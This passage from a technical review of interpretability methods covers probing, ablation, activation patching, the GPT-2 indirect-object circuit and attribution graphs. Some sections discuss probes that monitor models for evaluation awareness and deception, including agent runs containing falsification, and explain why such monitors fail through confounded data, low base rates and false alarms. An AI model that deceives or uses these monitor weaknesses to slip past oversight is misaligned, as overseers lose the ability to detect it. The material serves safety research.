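| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The usual probe had a false-positive rate of 94.5% on rewritten messages, and between 94% and 95% at the other reported layers. Prompt length can't explain this, because the benchmark questions and chat messages were matched for length. Formal language can't explain it either, because the probe flagged almost none of the chat messages rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout.

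It is less clear what the results show about the model. The rewritten messages count as ordinary use because of where they came from, but the model receives only a four-option question, which it could reasonably treat as a test. The first line of a MuTual dialogue counts as a test, though it may contain nothing to suggest one. The experiment does show that the usual probe cannot separate "this is a test" from "this looks like a benchmark question".

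Devbunova tested the second probe on held-out prompts from the same four sources, so its apparent success could come from recognising MuTual dialogues and DeepSeek's writing style. A harder trial used 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks that test whether models comply with harmful requests. These prompts are real tests but are not laid out like an exam, and neither probe classified any of them as a test.

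The remedy is to test a probe on prompts that break the suspected link and on sources it never saw in training. Changing only half of the data is not enough. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, half of the test set comes from MASK, a benchmark, but the ordinary prompts for both training and testing come from WildChat, another collection of real conversations. A probe that had only learned to recognise WildChat would do well on that test.

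### Information the model does not use

Even if a probe detects exactly the right property, the model may never use that property. Elazar and colleagues tested this on BERT with amnesic probing, which removes a property from the model's activations and measures how well the model still predicts words.

They trained a linear probe and removed its direction $w$ from every activation:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

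Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a probe, removes the direction it uses, and trains a new probe on what is left, because other directions may carry the same information. It repeats this until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Since removing anything might damage the model, a comparison run removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94%.

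| Property removed from the final layer | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Part of speech is the clearest example of a property the model uses. Removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. Without part of speech, BERT often replaced small grammatical words with nouns and verbs, such as "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". When the researchers supplied the part of speech again and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that they had removed little else of importance. Phrase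 starts were easy to decode, but removing them did not lower accuracy. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six is a small number for a correlation.

Elazar and colleagues also concluded that grammatical relations matter for word prediction, but their comparison provides little support for this. They removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones hurt prediction almost as much.

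A result of "no damage" also needs careful interpretation. The phrase-start result applies only to the final layer. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase-start information from the middle layers did some harm. Later layers can also rebuild what an analyst removes. When the researchers removed part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. INLP also leaves nonlinear information in place.

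Removing a single direction is an even weaker test. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". In probes for deception, *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that carried the label, depending on the model.

Analysts can also add a probe's direction instead of removing it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports probes with an AUROC of up to 0.86 across 35 open models. But adding the direction at one layer barely changed behaviour in the three models tested that way.

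### Removing too little or too much

Amnesic probing assumes analysts can remove one property cleanly. Canby, Davies and colleagues measured how far this is true in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". They used interventions to try to change or erase the subject's number (singular or plural) without affecting the number of "keys".

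They checked each intervention with separate validation probes, trained on different data in which the two numbers were independent. Let $\hat P$ be the validation probe's prediction of the subject's number after the intervention, and $P^*$ the prediction that a perfect intervention would produce. For an intervention that swaps singular for plural,

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*),$$

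where $\delta$ is a distance between probability distributions that runs from 0 to 1. For erasure, $P^*$ gives singular and plural equal probability, and the distance is rescaled to keep the same range. Selectivity here is one minus the (rescaled) change in the prediction for "keys". It has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on two tasks. Reliability combines the two scores in a harmonic mean, $2CS/(C+S)$, so an intervention that does nothing gets no credit for its perfect selectivity.

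| Method, final layer of BERT | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Swaps the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Swaps the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases the value, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the value, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

These scores are for the strength at which each method was most reliable. Stronger interventions changed the target property more completely but also damaged the other property more. No method was reliable at every layer. AlterRep was best in BERT's last three layers, while FGSM and similar methods, which use gradients to find a small change that flips a nonlinear probe's prediction, were best in the first nine.

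Amnesic probing uses INLP, which has low completeness. If an analyst erases a property with INLP and the model behaves as before, much of the property may still have been present. With a method like FGSM, a large effect may instead come from damage to something else.

Part of INLP's low score may be an artefact, as Canby and colleagues acknowledge. Every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the validation probes were not trained on activations like the ones produced by erasing number, and their predictions there may be unreliable. This is also a reason to prefer swapping a property's value to erasing it, since a sentence about "boy" has a natural counterpart about "boys". AlterRep, which swaps the value using the same classifiers as INLP, was far more reliable.

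The experiment covers one task in one small model. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so analysts can report completeness and selectivity for larger models too.

### Deception probes and rare cases

A probe used as an alarm needs a threshold, and a probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a usable one. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents that use tools, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for its falsification probe. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. A broader detector, which also covered concealment and evasive answers, had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

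Google's Gemini produced the agent runs, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe can therefore use GLM's activations to distinguish transcripts with falsification from others, but it doesn't detect an intention to deceive inside Gemini.

Boxo and colleagues tested probes on deceptive and honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for those above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason at length. Probe results on a small model may not hold for a large one.

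Even a much better probe raises mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a deception probe catches 95% of deceptive answers, flags 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest answers, which is 999. The share of flagged answers that are really deceptive, known as precision, is

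$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} = \frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\%.$$

If half the answers were deceptive, as in a balanced test set, the same probe would have a precision of 99%. AUROC would be the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common deception is.

A precision of 9% may be good enough if a flag only sends the answer to a second, more careful check, since a flagged answer is almost 90 times as likely to be deceptive as an average one. It would be far too low for blocking answers automatically or announcing that a model had lied. Reaching 50% precision at the same recall would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, which is too low to confirm with a small test set. Even if a probe raised no false alarms on 100 honest examples, its true false-positive rate could still be about 3%.

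*AgentDecept* gives false positives per turn but detections per run, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. If false alarms were independent, a false positive rate of 1% per turn would flag about 18% of innocent 20-turn runs.

### Six standards for probing

Barez and colleagues end their review of probing with six standards, which line up with most of these failures.

| Standard | Failure it can catch |
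|---|---|
| Report control-task baselines | The probe memorised the labels |
| Use the simplest probe that will do | The probe computed the property itself |
| Test causal relevance, for example by amnesic probing or patching | The model doesn't use the information |
| Show the trend across layers as well as the peak | One layer scored well by luck |
| Keep "encoded" separate from "used" | The wording turns decodability into a causal claim |
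| Repeat with other random seeds and data splits | The score depended on one lucky split |

None of the six checks reliably catches a confounded dataset. Devbunova's misleading probe was linear, gave nearly the same result at every layer she lists, and was tested with five-fold cross-validation, which repeats the training on different splits of the data. A control task would not have exposed the problem, because random labels break the link between layout and label that the probe relied on. A causal test might have seemed to confirm the probe's result, since removing layout information could easily change how a model answers multiple-choice questions. Only prompts that separated layout from purpose revealed the problem.

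A deception probe could meet all six standards and still be wrong in ten of every eleven alarms if deception is rare. Anyone who proposes a probe as a monitor should also report its recall at a stated false-positive rate, the number of negative examples used to measure that rate, and an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

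## Circuits found by ablation and patching

Attention patterns and probes each describe one place in a model, while a circuit is a claim about how several components work together to produce a behaviour. Analysts therefore have to find out what each component contributes and which later components use its output. They do this mainly by ablation and activation patching.

### Three ways to ablate a component

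An analyst ablates an attention head by replacing its output with another value while the model runs on a prompt. The later layers then run as usual, and the analyst measures how much the answer changes, which depends on the replacement value.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. This is the simplest choice, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt, later layers may depend on that constant, and zero ablation removes it along with everything specific to the prompt. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of reference prompts, which keeps the constant part and removes what varies. Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other prompt, usually the original with a key word changed.

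With mean ablation, the choice of reference prompts determines what information the analyst removes. If a name comes next in all of them, the ablation removes the information about which name it is but preserves the information that a name comes next. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends zero ablation for analysts who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for those who only want to know how the model picks the name.

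### Activation patching step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break activation patching down into three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the analyst saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the analyst records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the analyst replaces one component's activation with the saved one from the clean run.

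If "Paris" becomes much more likely in the patched run than in the corrupted one, the component carries information that matters for the answer. A common metric is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Analysts usually put the effect on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

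If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is $(2+1)/(3+1) = 0.75$, so the patch restores 75% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. The effects of separate components need not add up to 100%, so this percentage can't be read as the component's share of a total.

An analyst can also insert a corrupted activation into the clean run. This tests whether the model can still give the right answer without the component's clean activation, whereas restoring a clean activation tests whether the component can bring back the right answer in a corrupted run. The two tests can rank the same components very differently.

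### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary", and the plausible wrong answer is the subject, "John".

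The researchers filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Their metric was the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model and task. The likely reason is a stricter score, on which the model also fails if it prefers some third word to both names. (Wang and colleagues found that it gives the right name an average probability of only 49%.)

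Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together solve the task, roughly by listing the names, dropping any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. They took their substitute activations from sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", where neither earlier name is the obvious answer.

The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output by path patching. Ordinary patching changes what every later component receives, so it can't separate a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. For each path, they chose a sender head and a receiver, such as the query input of a later head. They ran the model on the original sentence and on the three-name sentence and saved both sets of activations. They then reran the original sentence with the sender set to its three-name value and all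 other heads frozen at their original values, and recorded what the receiver got. In a last run on the original sentence, they inserted only that recorded value and let everything after it recompute. The fall in the logit difference measured how much the route from sender to receiver mattered.

With the output as the receiver, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 strongly increased the logit difference (the first number is the layer). Their attention weight on the indirect object averaged 0.59. To find out what these heads move, the researchers multiplied the residual stream at each name by the head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three name-mover heads.

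Using the name movers' queries as the receiver, the researchers found four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject). These heads attend from the last word to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. When they patched the paths from all four heads to those queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads therefore reduce the name movers' attention to the subject in a normal run.

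S-inhibition heads pass on both which name repeats and where that name first occurred. To separate the two signals, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences in which one signal or both pointed to the wrong name. The logit difference was 3.55 before patching. It fell to 1.77 with the name signal reversed, −0.99 with the position signal reversed, and −3.16 with both reversed, so the model relies more on position than on the name.

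| Class | Heads | Attention in the example | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | From "went" to the first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name repeats, and where |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | Signal the same thing, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | From the last word to the second "John" | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
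| Name-mover | 3 | From the last word to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Varies | Raise the logit of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

One duplicate-token head and two induction heads have less distinct attention patterns than the table suggests. Later heads also use the induction heads' output in an unusual way, as information about where "John" first appeared rather than to predict repeated text. The researchers did not work out how this happens.

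The researchers found the backup heads by accident. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they ablated all three known ones at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They added to the circuit the eight heads with the largest direct effects that were not already in another class, though only four of these behave much like name movers in a normal run. They suspect the redundancy comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but did not test this.

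### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. $F(M)$ is the full model's average logit difference, and $F(C)$ is the same average with every head outside the circuit $C$ mean-ablated.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's, so a faithful circuit has a small $|F(M) - F(C)|$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's score of 3.56. All the MLPs ran normally in this test. When the researchers ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads are only part of the computation.

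A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the model uses. Suppose two separate groups of heads can each produce "Mary" without the other. Either group would pass the faithfulness test alone, but an explanation that mentions only one of them is wrong about the model. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar as the analyst removes parts of the circuit from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

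$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. The number of subsets is far too large to test them all. The gap was small when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for bad cases by adding heads to $K$ one at a time, they found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. (It is a coincidence that the faithfulness figure is also 87%.) These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them. The circuit thus failed the hardest completeness test.

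Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other circuit heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is needed because a backup head may matter only after the name movers are gone. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low bar.

The researchers also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative name movers or the heads with blurry attention patterns. With a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, it matched the model better than the 26-head circuit did. But its incompleteness was easier to show, because removing random heads or whole classes of heads was enough. An analyst who chose between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have picked the one that omits more of the mechanism.

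The researchers used the circuit to correctly predict how the model would behave on new prompts. If the model finds the answer by detecting repeated names, repeating the indirect object should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model ranked the subject above the indirect object rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about the subject instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

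### Corruptions and metrics that change the answer

Zhang and Nanda used GPT-2 small to study how much patching results depend on the method. In 500 of these sentences, they corrupted the second "John", either by swapping it for "Mary" or by adding random noise to its embedding, the vector that represents the word at the start of the network. They then patched every head and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

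With these corruptions, Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and the first "Mary", almost every variant of the method detected all three. They attribute this to the different information each corruption lets the analyst trace. Swapping the second "John" changes which of the two names is correct, while replacing the first two names changes what the names are.

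Noise also disrupts the mechanism being studied. In clean runs, the name movers gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58. After noise, they gave 0.26 to the indirect object and 0.21 to the subject. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values brought back the full logit difference after a swap (1.04 on the normalised scale), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever possible, because they leave the prompt as ordinary text that the model can handle.

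The choice of corruption method also affects larger claims. Earlier researchers corrupted factual prompts with noise and concluded that language models recall facts mainly in their early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL when they used noise, but it hardly stood out when they swapped one subject for another, as in the Eiffel Tower example. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

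The choice of metric can also hide components. After the swap, the average probability of the original answer is only 0.03, so a head that suppresses this answer can lower its probability by at most 0.03. The detection threshold was a fall of about 0.027. The negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022 and went undetected, but measuring logit difference revealed it. Logit difference is also unaffected by a head that raises the logits of all names equally, which is useful because such a head doesn't help choose between them.

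### Fragile faithfulness scores

Faithfulness scores vary with the method. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They retested the indirect-object circuit, which had a published score of 87%, with small changes to the procedure.

Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating the outside heads at every token position, which ignores the position-specific detail in the original circuit, also lowered scores. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. A node is a whole component and an edge is a connection from one component to another, so ablating an edge changes the input to only one later component. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so ablating edges at specific positions tests their hypothesis most closely. The median score on that test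 was well over 100%, which means the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

A circuit's score, which is its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, also depends on whether the analyst averages over prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% if the analyst averages first. If the analyst calculates a percentage for each prompt first, the scores are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

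Scores for individual prompts varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Sentences with the subject first also scored higher than those with the indirect object first. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and large errors that cancel out can produce an average near 100 percent.

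A task has no single correct circuit until the analyst chooses an ablation. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, so the algorithm was not in doubt. One program reports what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It uses a connection that carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection doesn't count.

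### Edits that act through a dormant route

An activation carries much more than the property an analyst is studying, so analysts sometimes patch only one direction within it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, warned that such an edit can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

A small example network takes an input $x$ of 1 or −1 and has three neurons, $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$. Its output is $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. In normal runs the output equals $x$ and comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron also equals $x$ but has no effect on the output. The second neuron has a weight of 2 in the output but contributes nothing because it is always zero.

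An analyst patches the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ from a run with $x = 1$ into a run with $x = -1$. The activation changes from $(-1, 0, -1)$ to $(0, 1, -1)$, and the output flips from −1 to 1. The patch takes the difference between the two runs in the first neuron and adds part of it to the second, which changes the output even though neither neuron contributes to it in normal runs. The flip can therefore mislead the analyst into concluding that the network uses this direction to represent $x$.

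This example violates what Lin and Liu call pathway exclusivity, the assumption that a patch has not opened another route to the same behaviour. One useful check is to patch the entire activation of the neurons concerned. In the example, copying the first two neurons from the $x = 1$ run gives $(1, 0, -1)$, and the output stays at −1. A direction that has more effect than the whole component containing it is suspect, particularly if an automated search picked it for its large effect.

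### Compensation and interacting components

The backup heads show that a component can matter even when ablating it changes little. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) analyses this by comparing the two directions of patching.

In the earlier example, restoring a component raised the logit difference from −1 to 2, a gain of 3. Suppose that corrupting the same component in the clean run lowers the logit difference only from 3 to 2.5, a loss of 0.5. They define the interaction as

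$$\text{interaction} = \text{loss from corrupting} - \text{gain from restoring} = 0.5 - 3 = -2.5.$$

A negative interaction means the component matters less when the rest of the model has the right information, for example because other heads can perform the same function. A positive interaction means the component matters more, for example because it depends on other heads. If the later layers were linear, the interaction would be zero. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove that the interaction is small when the clean and corrupted prompts produce similar activations.

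One experiment patched each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in both directions on 1,000 pairs, each with an indirect-object sentence and a three-name sentence. Restoring a head means copying its activation from the indirect-object sentence into the run on the three-name sentence, and corrupting it means copying in the other direction. Restoring the name mover 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head did, but corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.294, which ranked 12th. Restoring any one of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads did almost nothing, because a three-name sentence contains no repetition to detect, and these heads ranked between 19th and 139th. When corrupted, all nine ranked in the top 26. Patching in only one direction would have underrated either the name mover or these nine heads.

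How far the two rankings agree depends on the prompts, as the rank correlations show (1 means the same order).

| Task and model | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | The names trade places | 0.919 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
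| Indirect object, GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |

But closely matched prompts do not solve the problem. When the corrupted sentence only swapped the names and heads were corrupted one at a time, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26, though one had ranked second with the three-name sentences.

Groups of heads interact too. Corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while corrupting only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads must therefore shift the output towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted. They favour the correct name when the circuit is intact, since corrupting them then lowered the logit difference by 1.44. This drop also measures the circuit's faithfulness, and it is about three times the gap of 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported for the same circuit. Their study used mean ablation and kept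 the circuit's heads only at particular token positions, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues used resample ablation at all positions.

The label "backup" fits some heads better than others. After the researchers removed the name movers, the effect of corrupting head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as one would expect of a backup. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers.

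If ablating a single component has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Ablating groups of components together is a better test, but there are too many possible groups to try them all.

### Errors in attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every prompt, which soon becomes too expensive in a large model. Analysts therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from the gradient of the metric. If $\delta$ is the change that a patch would make to an activation $a$, and $m(a)$ is the resulting value of the metric, then

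$$m(a + \delta) - m(a) = \underbrace{\nabla m \cdot \delta}_{\text{estimate}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where the matrix $H$ of second derivatives describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. It is accurate if the metric responds to the patch in roughly a straight line, and it can be badly wrong if the response curves.

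*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares attribution patching estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. It reports the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. It also tests a correction that adds the second term, either in one step or by splitting the patch into five smaller steps.

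| Model and task | Attribution patching (%) | One-step correction (%) | Five-step correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

On Pythia-410M, the activation changes were so large that the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall, errors for the largest model in the table stayed at around half the range or more with every method the researchers tried. They corrupted the prompts for that task by replacing the third token with a random one, which may make the changes unusually abrupt. Errors could be smaller with matched prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum.

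Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between the curvature of a component's own activation function and the curvature of the whole network's response. Earlier fixes relied on the assumption that the error comes from the activation function's curvature, but correcting with that value alone gave errors above 750%.

These errors can change which heads end up in a circuit. On the indirect-object task, exact patching ranked head 4.11 of GPT-2 in 7th place, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, while Wang and colleagues class it as a previous-token head.)

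A second term that is large relative to the estimate can be a sign that the estimate is inaccurate. On Pythia-410M, flagging components where this ratio exceeded 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. This flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. That is good enough for choosing which components to patch exactly, which is the safest use of attribution patching.

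### Reporting a circuit

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their experiments differed. A report on a circuit needs enough detail for readers to notice such differences.

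The report should give the metric's formula and the raw values behind any percentage. "87%" is much less informative than "3.10 of 3.56, averaged over prompts before dividing". The report should also state whether the effects come from exact patching or gradient estimates, and which components the analysts checked with exact patching.

To understand the corruption, readers need an example of a clean prompt and its corrupted version, the direction of patching, and the substitute value. If that value was an average, they also need the number and type of reference prompts, because Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness score rose with the number of reference prompts. Lan and colleagues advise using several sets of prompts and tracking how the result varies.

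The report should specify the circuit's granularity, including whether it consists of layers, heads, neurons or features, whether the analysts ablated nodes or edges, and at which token positions. It should also list the components they left intact. If a report states only that 26 heads recover 87% of a behaviour, readers will probably assume that those heads are enough on their own, even if all the MLPs were left intact too.

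The unexplained share consists of the faithfulness gap and the worst completeness result, which are 0.46 and 3.09 for the indirect-object circuit. Reporting only the faithfulness gap would make the circuit look far more complete than it is. A reader cannot tell from either number whether a different search would have found another circuit that fits as well.

Finally, the report should describe the prompts on which the circuit fails, including the spread of scores across prompts and any templates on which it scores worse than the rest. The circuit fails when its answer differs from the model's, for example when it picks "John" in a sentence the model completes correctly. Such a failure means the explanation is missing something. A circuit that gives the same wrong answer as the model has passed the test.

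## Circuits drawn as attribution graphs

An attribution graph includes the MLPs, which the 26-head circuit for indirect objects leaves out. The graph's nodes are features with labels such as "Texas", and its edges show how much each feature raised or lowered later features and the output on one prompt. Analysts compute the graph from a simplified replacement of the model, so they have to test it by intervening on the model itself.

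### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Single neurons make poor nodes because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature activations $f$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ from the list:

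$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the difference between $h$ and $\hat h$, plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction.

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same structure, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it can replace the MLP. Features are much easier to connect through a transcoder because it bypasses the MLP's nonlinear function, which makes each feature's effect depend on everything else in the activation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.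 *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) adds that, for a given input, transcoders and the outputs of attention heads together form a strictly linear graph.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built Anthropic's version of the method on a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to every later layer as well as their own. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP, the features $a^\ell$ and the predicted output $\hat y^\ell$ are

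$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}} x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. The reason for writing across layers is that models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of length seven that consisted only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this to Copenhagen features in layer 1.

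### From replacement model to graph

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's prediction gives the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably higher. The figure doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small commercial model in their main study, whose transcoder had 30 million features but almost twice the reconstruction error (21.7% against 11.5%).

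A replacement model that gives a different answer half the time cannot explain the original model's answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run and hold them constant. They also add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the original output on that prompt. This match is not evidence for the graph, because the error terms would produce it even if the transcoder were useless.

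The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. With attention and normalisation frozen, the edge from node $s$ to node $t$ is a product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ sums every route from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the attention heads. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path that reaches one stops there.

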